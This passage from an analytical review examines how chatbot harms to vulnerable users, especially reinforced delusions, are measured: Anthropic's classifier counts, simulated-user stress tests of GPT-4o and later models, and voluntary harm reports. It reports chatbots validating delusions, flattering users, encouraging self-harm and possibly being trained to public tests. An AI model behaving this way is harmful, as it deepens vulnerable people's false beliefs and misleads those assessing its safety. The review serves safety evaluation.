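### The rise from late 2024 to late 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers could not repeat the December count on older ones. They instead classified 563,612 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which the company keeps for longer. The sample included about 43,000 conversations a month from October 2024 to October 2025 and fewer from November 2025.

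The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025. The researchers applied the same definitions and classifier to every month, so a change in either can't explain the rise. OpenAI would need this kind of retrospective measurement for its own earlier baseline.

The rated conversations are not a representative sample, because people choose which ones to rate and are more likely to rate a reply that was unusually good or bad. The small screening model kept about 22% of the rated conversations it was tested on, compared with 7.35% of ordinary ones. Actualized reality distortion reached about 1% of rated conversations in August 2025, about 20 times the rate in ordinary conversations that December.

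A sample of rated conversations can show a trend simply because users rate different conversations. Suppose that 100 rated conversations include 5 with distorted beliefs and 40 complaints about faulty code. If a better model halves the complaints, only 80 rated conversations remain, and the distorted share rises from 5% to 6.25% although the number of distorted conversations is still 5. Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility. They also suggest that users may have become more comfortable telling Claude about their troubles, or that more vulnerable people may have begun to leave ratings.

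Personal topics such as relationships and mental health took up a growing share of the rated conversations, but the rate of distortion also rose within those topics. The shift in topics therefore can't account for the whole increase.

The rise began at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the researchers do not attribute it to either model. The rate climbed over several months rather than jumping on the release date, and the people using Claude and rating its replies may have changed during that time. There was no comparison group of similar users who kept the old model.

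A fall in the same data would need the same caution. If a new model wrote worse code and complaints doubled from 40 to 80, the distorted share in the example would drop from 5% to 3.6%. Actualized reality distortion did decline somewhat after its August peak. A company could have credited a newer model with that decline, but the evidence would have been no better than the evidence against Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

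In the same summary where it reported the rise, Anthropic wrote that sycophantic behaviour, which it measured separately, had been declining from one generation of Claude to the next. Both can be true if users were bringing Claude more difficult conversations.

### Users liked the conversations that misled them

Users gave a thumbs up to an above-average share of the conversations that the classifier rated as having moderate or severe potential for distortion, whether of beliefs, values or actions. The share fell below average when users regretted what they had done, but it stayed above average when they had adopted a false belief and apparently acted on it.

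User satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of safety for this kind of harm. Among the rated conversations, approval rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, while the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion also rose. A developer that tracked only approval would have seen only improvement. OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when users in a trial preferred a version of GPT-4o that it soon had to withdraw because the model flattered users.

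Ratings can also affect how the next model behaves, because developers train preference models, which score possible replies, on people's judgments of which reply is better. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite bad answers, generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen replies supported distortion about as often as replies picked without the preference model. That is better than users' ratings alone would predict, but a developer could not rely on this preference model to remove the distortion.

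### How many conversations it takes to detect a fall

At a rate of 0.076%, 1.5 million conversations contain about 1,140 severe cases. Whether that is enough to detect a decline depends on how much such counts vary by chance.

The standard error of a count of rare, independent events is roughly its square root. It follows that the square root of the count has a standard error of about ½, however large the count is, and that the difference between two such square roots has a standard error of about 0.71. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the usual 5% significance level, the expected difference must be 2.8 times that, or 1.98. Let *N* be the number of cases expected before the change and *r* the fraction of the rate that remains after it. With equally large samples from both periods:

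√*N* − √(*rN*) = 1.98, so *N* = (1.98 / (1 − √*r*))²

*N* is about 46 for a halving (*r* = 0.5) and about 352 for a 20% fall (*r* = 0.8). Dividing *N* by the rate gives the number of conversations needed in each period.

| Rate before the change | To detect a halving | To detect a 20% fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.076% | 60,000 | 460,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.6 million | 35 million |
| 1 in a million | 46 million | 352 million |

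Anthropic's sample was therefore large enough to detect a 20% fall in severe reality distortion potential. With a second sample of the same size, Anthropic would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as small as 11%. The very worst exchanges might occur only once in a million conversations. To detect a halving of that rate, the developer would have to classify 46 million conversations from each period.

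These numbers are calculated as if the conversations were independent, which they aren't quite. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations and had about 639,000 left after keeping one per user. A few people with many troubled conversations can make the count vary more than the formula allows, so the real requirements are somewhat higher.

### Why classifier error matters more

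A large developer can reduce random error by sampling more conversations, but the number of classifier mistakes grows with the sample.

The December count has a sampling error of about 6% in either direction. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 10,000 as severe, it would add 150 false cases to the sample, or 13% of the reported total. A check on 50 conversations is far too small to detect that error rate. By the rule of three, even if the classifier made no mistakes on 50 harmless conversations, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 6%.

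For rarer events, nearly all the flags would be false alarms. Among 46 million conversations with a true rate of one in a million, the same classifier would flag 46 real cases (if it missed none) and 4,600 harmless ones. Halving the real cases would remove 23 flags, but the total varies by about 130 through chance alone. A minor classifier update that cut false alarms by a twentieth would remove 230.

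This can happen even with much more common categories. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from four countries, used a classifier that agreed well with a human reader overall. But for messages whose purpose was to express something, its precision was only 35% and its recall 78%, so it counted more than twice as many cases as there were. The researchers treated the result as an upper bound. Anthropic's count can't be corrected the way epidemiologists correct medical test results, because Sharma and colleagues report neither the precision nor the false-alarm rate for severe cases.

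Clio's privacy rules prevent trained people from reading the flagged conversations to check the grades, although a small team could manage the 1,140 or so severe ones. Anthropic's staff can read conversations that users have shared through the feedback button, and they checked some of the guidance study's grades that way. A classifier that does well on those conversations may still do worse on ordinary traffic, where cases are much rarer.

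It is also hard to notice a badly worded classifier question without seeing the transcripts, as Anthropic (2026) concluded after letting three outside groups use the tool, which it has renamed Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that staff withheld one entire set of results from the University of Oxford's group because they suspected that a misphrased question had made it misleading. The appendix warns that results overstate harm if the question forces Claude to find a problem in every conversation, and that the tool's descriptions of groups of conversations tend to give the most negative interpretation. The December ratings avoid the first problem because "none" was an option, but the second could affect the study's more lurid summaries, such as the one about stalking.

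### A partial model for disclosure

Sharma and colleagues published their classification instructions in full, so OpenAI or Google could run the same count on their own traffic, and outsiders can dispute the definition of a severe case. The researchers reported an increase that reflects badly on Anthropic, their employer, and warned against treating their rates as precise. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, included their paper, *Who's in Charge?*, in its 2026 programme.

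The numbers come from one company, whose users write an unusual amount of software, and nobody outside the company has checked them against the conversations. The study also treats each conversation separately. If a delusion grows over ten short conversations, the classifier may record ten mild cases. A user who has 50 bad conversations also counts for more than a user who has a single disastrous conversation.

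The outside groups that used Anthropic's tool in 2026 came from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They chose their own questions and could publish unwelcome results, but none reported on delusions. Each worked with about 250,000 conversations. At the December rate, a sample of that size would contain 190 severe cases, enough to detect a fall of about 27% or more.

To measure a trend, Anthropic would have to repeat the count with the same classifier. That conflicts with its plan, stated in *Clio*, to keep updating the tool to the latest Claude models to improve privacy protection. After each update, both the old and new models would have to rate the new conversations.

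Anthropic does not appear to have repeated the count. The closest later measurement is the guidance study, which used conversations from March and April 2026. About 6% of them asked for personal guidance, and Claude was sycophantic in 9% of those, or roughly 0.5% of all conversations. This figure can't show whether distorted beliefs have become rarer since December, though it happens to match the December share with moderate or severe potential for them. The two studies used different classifiers, and flattering someone's career plan is different from confirming a persecution theory.

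Anthropic also reported that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor when giving relationship guidance. The result came from a stress test in which the new model had to continue real conversations that older models had handled badly. Anthropic uses the same method for conversations about suicide and self-harm, and acknowledges that the method doesn't measure how likely Claude is to respond well from the start of a conversation.

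Some later tests showed no improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, disclosed some regressions in replies to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. Anthropic wrote that new standing instructions for Claude on its website had largely dealt with these regressions. It described the user wellbeing results for Claude Opus 5, released in July, as comparable to those for Opus 4.8.

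Anthropic can repeat a measurement of real traffic. It used its privacy-preserving system to study how people use Claude for economic purposes in November 2025 and again in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). But the only published measurement of distorted beliefs in Claude's ordinary traffic is still the one from the week in December 2025.

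## Tests by outside researchers

Outside researchers can't repeat Anthropic's count because they have no access to its users' conversations. But they can simulate the same troubled user with an old chatbot and a new one and compare the replies. A clinician or researcher writes the scenarios, and a language model, or sometimes a person, plays the user for several exchanges. Human raters or a language model applying written criteria then score the replies. In most of these tests, recent versions of ChatGPT replied better than GPT-4o did, but the size of the improvement varied from test to test.

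### One test from start to finish

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. Its test, SIM-VAIL, has 30 simulated users. Psychiatrists on the team wrote the user profiles by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed, getting help with a risky plan or glorifying an extreme state of mind.

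Claude Sonnet 4.5 played all 30 users. Its instructions were to stay in character and steer the chatbot towards a clinically relevant failure without directly asking for dangerous instructions. Each conversation ended when Sonnet 4.5 detected such a failure, or after ten turns. Each user talked to each model three times, for a total of 810 conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored each conversation from 1 to 10 on 13 dimensions, including overall "concerning behavior".

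Sonnet 4.5 itself had the best average score for concerning behaviour, 1.02, almost the lowest possible. GPT-5 came next with 3.02, and xAI's Grok 4 did worst. Scores were worst for users with psychosis or mania, and worsened as conversations went on. When the researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue, the chatbot's replies stayed less concerning for at least five more turns. This is experimental evidence that one bad reply makes the next more likely, at least when a model plays the user.

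Newer versions generally scored better than older ones, but this finding is based on few comparisons. GPT-5 scored better than GPT-4o, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored better than Sonnet 3.7, but Grok 4 scored worse than Grok 3. The fourth pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are a smaller and a larger model of the same generation.

Claude models played the user, judged the replies and also scored best, so the researchers ran several checks. GPT-5.2 rescored all the conversations, and its scores correlated with those of Opus 4.5 at 0.91. The researchers also retested Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 as both user and judge, and its score rose to 1.9 (lower is better). They take this as ruling out favouritism, because 1.9 is still better than GPT-5's 3.02. But the 3.02 came from the Claude user and judge, so the two scores are not directly comparable. In another check, models did score their own replies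 more leniently than other models scored them.

In the clinical validation, 27 doctors rated 375 exchanges without knowing which chatbot had replied. The judge's scores correlated with a doctor's at 0.49, and two doctors' scores correlated at only 0.41. The judge is better than 0.49 suggests because a single doctor's ratings are noisy. If doctors' errors are independent, one doctor's ratings would correlate at √0.41, or about 0.64, with the average of a very large panel. Dividing 0.49 by 0.64 gives the judge's expected correlation with that panel, about 0.77.

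It is less clear whether it would be the right panel. Only ten of the 27 doctors gave a specialty, and none of those ten was a psychiatrist. Weilnhammer, a psychiatrist who helped design the test, agreed more closely with the judge's scores for whole conversations (0.73 on a related scale). Microsoft paid for the doctors' ratings and employs the senior author. Its chatbot, Copilot, was not among the nine tested.

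The University of Oxford, where part of the team works, warns against reading the results as estimates of how often such exchanges occur in ordinary use, because the simulated users were trying to make the chatbot fail. The sample of 90 conversations per model is also small for measuring rare failures. By the rule of three, even no failures in 90 conversations would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3% in conversations of this kind.

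### GPT-4o against its successors

Four other tests compared GPT-4o with a later OpenAI model. They differ mainly in how much conversation comes before the reply.

*Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (Shen, Hamati and colleagues, 2026) tested replies to single messages. In late August 2025, the researchers entered 79 statements that a person with psychosis might make, and 79 similar statements without psychotic content, into three versions of ChatGPT. Clinicians rated the replies without knowing which version had produced them. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested 20-turn conversations in the ChatGPT app. The researchers' assistants copied each message by hand between ChatGPT and Kimi K2, a Chinese model that played the user.

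*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses real users' chat logs from the earlier study of delusional spirals. The researchers took 589 excerpts from 18 people's logs, gave each model an excerpt up to one of the user's messages, and had it write the next reply. An automated judge checked the replies for 16 behaviours. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) uses one long conversation written for the study, in which a researcher played "Lee", a depressed man who comes to believe that reality is a simulation. The team gave five models this conversation as history, followed by test messages. Human raters scored the replies without knowing which model wrote them.

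| Test | Measure | GPT-4o | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Odds of a worse rating for a psychotic prompt, compared with a control prompt | 14 times | 9 times (GPT-5 Auto) |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Harmful behaviours per turn in the app, with GPT-5 set at 1 | 3 | 1 (GPT-5) |
| Moore and colleagues | Rate of delusion-promoting behaviours | 50.3% | 15.6% (GPT-5.4) |
| Nicholls and colleagues | Average risk score, from 0 to 3 | 1.51 | 0.12 (GPT-5.2 Instant) |

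The result from Shen and colleagues seems to differ from the others. Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, said in *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* (Dolan, 2026) that they saw no difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5. Their measure is a ratio that compares responses to psychotic prompts with responses to control prompts on the same version. Its 95% intervals run from 6 to 37 for GPT-4o and from 4 to 21 for GPT-5 Auto, so the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement. The ratio also wouldn't change if a new version handled both kinds of prompt better to the same degree. The researchers ran the test five weeks before the October update, so the result can't contradict OpenAI's claim about that update.

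The same study found a much larger gap between paying and non-paying users. On the free version, the odds of a worse rating were 43 times as high for psychotic prompts as for control prompts. Jutla pointed out that ChatGPT had 900 million users but only 50 million subscribers. A test of the paid model therefore covers replies that only a small minority of users receive, and a developer could improve that model without changing the replies most users get.

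*DelusionEval* also shows how much a test built from old failures can overstate a model's improvement. The researchers chose excerpts in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, and its replies there showed delusion-promoting behaviours at a rate of 86.2%. When GPT-4o answered the same messages again, the rate was 50.3%. GPT-4o had written about two thirds of the original replies, so most of this apparent 42% improvement came from the selection of the excerpts and the randomness of the model's replies. The fair comparison, between the new GPT-4o replies and those of GPT-5.4, still shows a fall of 69%.

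Even that figure depends on the starting point. GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, had a rate of 32.3%, and the fall from there is 52%. The sycophancy rate was about 21% for GPT-4 Turbo, rose to 35.5% for GPT-4o, and was back to about 21% for GPT-5.4. Part of the progress since GPT-4o therefore reversed an earlier increase.

Between May and July 2026, Liao, Lim and colleagues ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each with simulated users who were either thinking about suicide or planning it (*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, 2026). An automated judge flagged an average of 1.4 harmful behaviours per conversation for Claude Sonnet 5, 2.1 for GPT-5.5, 12 for Grok 4.3, and between 12 and 17 for the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. The researchers tested only one version of each product, so the results can serve as a baseline but don't show a trend.

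The judge flagged something at least once in 48.3% of GPT-5.5's conversations and 46.7% of Sonnet 5's. These figures are hard to interpret without the judge's error rate, because a 20-turn conversation has 20 chances for a false alarm. If the judge wrongly flagged 3% of harmless replies, about 46% of conversations with a faultless chatbot would contain a flag (1 − 0.97²⁰). The average flag counts were higher than the 0.6 per conversation that false alarms at that rate would produce, which suggests that some failures were real. Six experts reviewed the definitions behind the flags, but their review was separate from the judge's scoring and doesn't provide an error rate.

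### What counts as a good reply

Automated judges do fairly well when the criteria are narrow. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, asked seven yes-or-no questions about each of 64 replies to users with psychosis. Two human raters agreed with each other at 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement. The best of three automated judges agreed with the humans' consensus at 0.75 and the worst at 0.56. A majority vote of the three did no better than the best one.

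The criteria are a bigger problem, because researchers disagree about what a chatbot should do. Reese and colleagues, who consulted psychologists and psychiatrists, mark a reply down for challenging the user's delusion, reasoning that a challenge is unlikely to help and may send the user looking for more evidence. Nicholls and colleagues count challenging the delusion as a safety behaviour, and Kirgis and colleagues give credit for pushback. If a developer trained a new version to push back more, its score would rise on two of these tests and fall on the third, even if every judge applied its criteria perfectly.

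A judge that is consistently too harsh or too lenient does limited damage to a comparison over time, because it treats both versions alike. A judge that responds to style is more worrying. If the new version adds a warm sentence and a hotline number to every reply, and the judge rewards this whatever else the reply contains, the score will improve more than the replies do. Clinicians would need to rate samples from both versions to detect this.

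### Short tests and long conversations

SIM-VAIL's conversations last at most ten turns, whereas Brooks's lasted three weeks. Nicholls and colleagues tested the effect of conversation length by giving models none of Lee's conversation, the first 50 turns, or all 116. GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with 50 turns and 2.12 with all 116. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant instead made more attempts to protect the user as the history grew. A short test would therefore have understated both the risk from GPT-4o and the safety of the newer models.

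*DelusionEval* is less encouraging about the newer models. GPT-5.4 showed more delusion-promoting behaviour when it was given more of the real conversation. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm in users with suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The two studies tested different models, and Lee's story may be easier to recognise as an emergency, since it ends with him believing that he can edit reality. The real logs are probably the better guide, because they come from many people and nobody scripted them to escalate.

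Averages over a conversation can also hide the point at which the chatbot does the right thing. Kirgis and colleagues found that, in the app, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred the user to outside help about equally often. GPT-4o's referrals peaked around the fourth turn and declined as the user's state worsened, while GPT-5's increased towards the end. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) followed 15 models through the same 30-day decline into psychosis and sorted them into four patterns of this kind, each of which causes harm in a different way.

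*Lost in Delusion* (2026) compared 4,200 matched conversations with distressed users, some of whom had a delusion and some of whom did not. The models detected the distress equally well in both groups but differed in whether they acted on it. The researchers hypothesize that each turn in which a chatbot leaves a delusion unchallenged makes it harder for the chatbot to intervene later.

Longer tests are expensive and hard to share. Moore and colleagues limited their main test to 20 messages partly because they could not reliably remove identifying details from longer excerpts, and they have not released the long ones. Lee is fictional, so his whole conversation is public, but it is roughly 22,000 words long, only about 2% of the length of Brooks's transcript.

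### How a score can improve while the failure rate rises

A fixed test keeps the users the same, so a change in who uses the chatbot can't affect the score. But the score does depend on how many scenarios of each kind the test's designer includes. If *w* is the share of scenarios of one kind and *f* is the chatbot's failure rate on them, the overall failure rate is the sum of *w* × *f* over all kinds. SIM-VAIL gives its 30 users equal weight, so mania counts for as much as depression, although depression is far more common.

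In the following invented example, most of the test conversations have users who say openly that they want to die, but most real at-risk conversations involve a delusion that grows slowly.

| | Share of test | Share of real at-risk conversations | Old version fails | New version fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open statements of suicidal intent | 80% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Slowly growing delusions | 20% | 90% | 10% | 14% |
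| **Overall, in the test** | | | **26%** | **10.8%** |
| **Overall, in real use** | | | **12%** | **13.6%** |

The developer can truthfully announce that failures on the test fell by 58%, even though failures in real use rose by 13%. The rise occurred because the new version does slightly worse in the situation that most at-risk users are in.

In the example, the new version gains 20 percentage points on open statements and loses 4 on delusions, so it is worse in real use if delusions make up more than 20/24, or about 83%, of at-risk conversations. Anyone could do this calculation if testers published separate scores for each kind of scenario and developers published how common each kind is. Testers often publish separate scores, but measuring how common each kind is requires production traffic, which no number of test conversations can replace.

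Even a test with perfect weights wouldn't measure how many at-risk conversations take place. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) generated 2,160 scenarios from 18 reported cases of harm, and a model rated 37% of the replies as making the situation worse. Basing the scenarios on real cases makes them more likely to resemble real conversations, but the 37% isn't a rate among users.

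### Public tests and vanished versions

Developers can train their models on a published test. The scenarios for SIM-VAIL and *DelusionEval* are freely available, and a model that has seen them may do well on them without improving elsewhere. SIM-VAIL partly guards against this because the simulated user writes new messages each time, but the 30 profiles stay the same. A tester could keep a second set of scenarios private and run both. If a new version improved on the public set but not on the hidden one, the developer probably trained it to the test. Such training may still teach a model to treat similar users better, in which case its results on the hidden set would improve too.

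Developers can also withdraw old versions before anyone tests them. OpenAI withdrew the most flattering version of GPT-4o within days in April 2025. Nicholls and colleagues used the original release from May 2024, which was less sycophantic than the versions that followed, so their baseline may understate ChatGPT's worst behavior. Testers can save an old model's replies and have new raters score them alongside those of later models. This works well when every model answers the same transcript, but not when a simulated user reacts to each reply, because a new conversation requires running the old model. Developers could solve this by keeping old versions available to researchers after withdrawing them from the public.

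Publication is slow, too. Shen and colleagues' results from August 2025 appeared in *JAMA Psychiatry* in March 2026, and by then OpenAI had released at least two more versions of ChatGPT, according to Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026).

### The app and the programming interface

Most large tests, including SIM-VAIL, use the model's programming interface (API), which lets researchers run thousands of conversations automatically. Users instead talk to the model through an app, which may add hidden instructions, filters and memory of earlier conversations. According to Stanford University's page on *DelusionEval*, the test may therefore underestimate delusion-linked behaviour in some real settings.

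Kirgis and colleagues ran the same 14 scenarios through the API and in the app. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app, where it referred users to help 40 times as often. GPT-5 behaved slightly better through the API. Someone who tested only the API would have found about a sixfold reduction in harmful behaviour from GPT-4o to GPT-5, while app users saw a threefold one. These ratios are rough, with 14 conversations per condition, but the error matters because it exaggerates the improvement.

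The researchers also compared their API results from early October 2025 with those the original test's developer obtained in August. Under the same model name, GPT-5 had gone from showing about ten times more harmful than protective behaviour to roughly the reverse. OpenAI updated GPT-5 on 3 October, so the reversal may well be the improvement that the company announced. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that testing is "practically for naught" if a model can change this much overnight, but that seems too pessimistic, because a dated test that anyone can repeat is a good way to detect such an improvement.

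Testing the app is slower but feasible. Liao and colleagues used the public version of every product, and Shen and colleagues used ChatGPT's website. Some safeguards can only be tested this way, including the parental alerts in ChatGPT for Teens. Common Sense Media and OpenAI disagree about how reliable those alerts are.

Scoring such a test requires little judgment because an alert either arrives or doesn't, but a small number of attempts leaves the failure rate uncertain. If 10 of 20 staged crises produced no alert, the true failure rate could be from about 27% to 73%. A tester would also need to stage harmless conversations to measure false alarms, because a system that alerted parents every day would never miss a crisis.

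## Harm reports collected by the Human Line Project

Tests with simulated users can't measure outcomes such as job loss or hospitalisation, so that evidence has to come from real people. The Human Line Project, a support group in Montreal for people who believe a chatbot harmed them or someone close to them, collects accounts through a form on its website. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues analysed 185 of these accounts in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (September 2026) and found delusions in 102 and deaths by suicide in four.

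Most of the dated accounts place the start of the harm in mid-2025. Reports of this kind would show much the same pattern if the harm had continued at a constant rate, so the dates are little evidence that chatbots have become safer since then.

### How the researchers coded the accounts

Between 7 August 2025 and 2 February 2026, 137 people filled in the form about themselves and 100 about someone else. The Human Line Project removed names and contact details and passed the responses to researchers at King's College London. They discarded duplicates and responses with too little detail, which left 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand accounts. Close relatives and partners wrote most of the second-hand accounts. About 68% of all accounts involved ChatGPT.

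Two raters with clinical experience read each account and marked each feature as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent. A third rater settled their disagreements, and the published figures count only features marked as present. Among other outcomes, 39 people went into hospital, 31 lost a job and 61 had a relationship break down.

In 50 of the 102 accounts with delusions, the raters found that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. It may also have done so in many of the other 52. The form for relatives and friends doesn't ask what the chatbot wrote, and some of these people may never have seen the conversations. The raters found that a chatbot had challenged someone's beliefs in only three of the 185 accounts.

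The two raters often disagreed about delusions. They gave the same rating 70.8% of the time, so they differed on about 54 accounts. Some of this agreement would have occurred by chance, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa for delusions was 0.52, which implies a *p*ₑ of about 39%. The raters therefore achieved roughly half of the agreement possible beyond chance. Morrin and colleagues suggest that the accounts were often too brief to show how firmly a person held a belief.

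Agreement was better on concrete events. Kappa was 1.00 for deaths by suicide and 0.74 for hospital admissions, but only 0.35 for whether the person had recovered. Counting hospital admissions would therefore give a more reliable comparison of accounts from different years than counting delusions.

The researchers could not check any account against medical records. The head of the Human Line Project co-wrote the paper, and two of the King's researchers receive funding from OpenAI for other work.

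### What relatives see and users don't

First-hand and second-hand accounts describe rather different problems.

| Feature marked as present | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions | 48% | 62% |
| Loss of insight | 22% | 60% |
| Isolation | 31% | 84% |
| Relationship breakdown | 19% | 48% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21% | 1% |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 55% | 9% |
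| Hospital admission | 20% | 22% |

Part of the gap exists because people in the middle of a delusion usually can't recognise it as one, while their relatives can. Morrin and colleagues add that relatives may be reporting more severe cases. The nearly equal rates of hospital admission count somewhat against this, although severely ill people may refuse treatment.

The form for relatives and friends has a specific question about isolation, which probably helps explain the 84%. It has no question about earlier diagnoses, so the 9% is surely too low. The overall figure of 32% for previous mental illness is therefore also too low, because it combines that 9% with the 55% from people who wrote about themselves.

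These differences could produce a false trend. If a mention on a popular podcast doubled the number of first-hand accounts, and the answers in each group stayed the same, the share of all accounts describing isolation would drop from 57% to 48%. Publishing the two groups separately, as Morrin and colleagues did, avoids this mistake.

### Why the most recent months look safer

Only 86 of the 185 accounts give a usable date for when the harm began, and most of these dates fall in the second and third quarters of 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that more people were using chatbots by then, and that in April 2025 OpenAI released its overly flattering version of GPT-4o and let ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. A real peak that spring and summer is plausible.

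The apparent decline afterwards is much less informative because the researchers' data end on 2 February 2026. Before filing a report, a person has to fall ill, realise that a chatbot may have played a part, and find the form. In the 84 accounts that gave a duration, symptoms lasted a median of four months. Someone whose delusion began in December 2025 and lasted that long would have recovered in April, two months too late to be in the study. Relatives can report sooner, and 24 of the second-hand accounts described ongoing symptoms, but relatives also need time to notice.

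In this invented example, the harm stays constant, with 20 people who will eventually file a report falling ill each month. Some report within the month, and the rest report gradually over the following months. An analyst counts the reports at the end of January.

| Month the harm began | People who will eventually report | Share who have reported by the end of January | Reports counted |
|---|---|---|---|
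| July | 20 | 90% | 18 |
| August | 20 | 80% | 16 |
| September | 20 | 70% | 14 |
| October | 20 | 55% | 11 |
| November | 20 | 40% | 8 |
| December | 20 | 25% | 5 |
| January | 20 | 10% | 2 |

If the developer had released a new model on 1 October, it would find 48 cases from the three months before the release and 24 from the three months after, and could announce in good faith that reported harm had halved. OpenAI's October 2025 update came three days into the fourth quarter, so a quarterly chart of the Human Line accounts could make the update look effective even if it wasn't.

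A fairer comparison allows the same reporting time for each month's cases. By the end of January, three months after October ended, 11 people who fell ill in October had reported it. By the end of October, three months after July ended, 11 people who fell ill in July had reported it, so this comparison shows no decline between the two months.

The analyst could also divide each count by the share of reports expected to have arrived. For January, 2 divided by 10% gives the correct figure of 20. But with a count as small as 2, the 95% confidence interval for the corrected figure runs from about 2 to 72. The correction also relies on people reporting as quickly as they did in the past, and a burst of news coverage can change that within a week.

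Sorting the reports by arrival date creates the opposite problem. People harmed by the old model continue to report for months after its replacement, so a developer could be blamed for a fault it has already fixed.

### What drug regulators learned about voluntary reports

Medicine has decades of experience with spontaneous reports, which are voluntary accounts of suspected harm from patients, relatives or clinicians. In the UK they go to the Yellow Card scheme, run by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar database, and manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive. A typical report describes the patient, the suspected drug, the reaction, its outcome and the person reporting it.

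People who report a drug to the Yellow Card scheme need only suspect that it caused harm, not prove it (MHRA, *The Yellow Card scheme*). The scheme is meant to give early warning that a product may need further investigation (MHRA, *What happens after you report?*). Such reports can give that warning quickly, as reports to the equivalent US system for vaccines did for a rotavirus vaccine in 1999. Morrin and colleagues similarly describe their own findings as preliminary signal detection.

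Most suspected reactions never reach these schemes. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for reactions and then checked how many had been reported. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Even for specific pairs of a drug and a serious reaction, the median was 85%.

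If 94% of cases go unreported, the true number is about 17 times the number of reports. The multiplier is between five and six if 82% go unreported, and 50 if 98% do. Reporting rates vary too much to use a single multiplier, even for similar conditions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin die and peel away. Only 4% of them were reported to the national programme. At one Australian centre, reports existed for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs.

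Constant underreporting would barely distort a trend, but small changes in it have large effects. If the unreported share rises from 94% to 97%, the number of reports halves even if the number of harms stays the same. Whether health professionals report adverse drug reactions depends partly on what they know and think about reporting, according to *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023). Reporting rules also affect the count. The MHRA asks for reports of every suspected reaction to a new medicine under additional monitoring, which has a black triangle on its leaflet, but only of serious ones for most established medicines. When a medicine loses its triangle, reports of headaches may fall even if patients have just as many.

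### Publicity and lawsuits

News coverage can have a larger effect than any of this. If the true number of cases fell from 1,000 to 500 while publicity raised the share reported from 6% to 15%, the number of reports would rise from 60 to 75. The developer would appear to have made the harm worse even though the number of cases had halved.

The Human Line Project was collecting its accounts during a period of intense news coverage. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) reviewed 71 news articles published between 16 September 2025 and 19 January 2026, covering 36 cases. Suicide was the outcome in 35 of the 61 articles (57%) with enough detail to classify, compared with about 2% of the Human Line accounts. People who learn about chatbot harm from the news may therefore not think to report milder cases, such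 as a relative who has stopped sleeping and lost a job.

The dates in this review also show how a search can create an apparent trend. Chung and colleagues looked for articles published since November 2022, but every article they included came from those four months. Newspapers had covered such cases earlier, as when the Guardian reported in 2024 on a mother who blamed a chatbot for her son's death. The researchers screened only the first 100 Google News results for each query, and these were probably skewed towards recent stories.

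A wave of lawsuits over a drug can add many reports about events from years earlier, because lawyers can file reports with the FDA and manufacturers have to pass on cases they learn about through litigation. The suits against OpenAI could have the same effect on any register of chatbot harm. They could also reduce reporting if lawyers advise families to keep their evidence for the court.

### Comparing reports about different products

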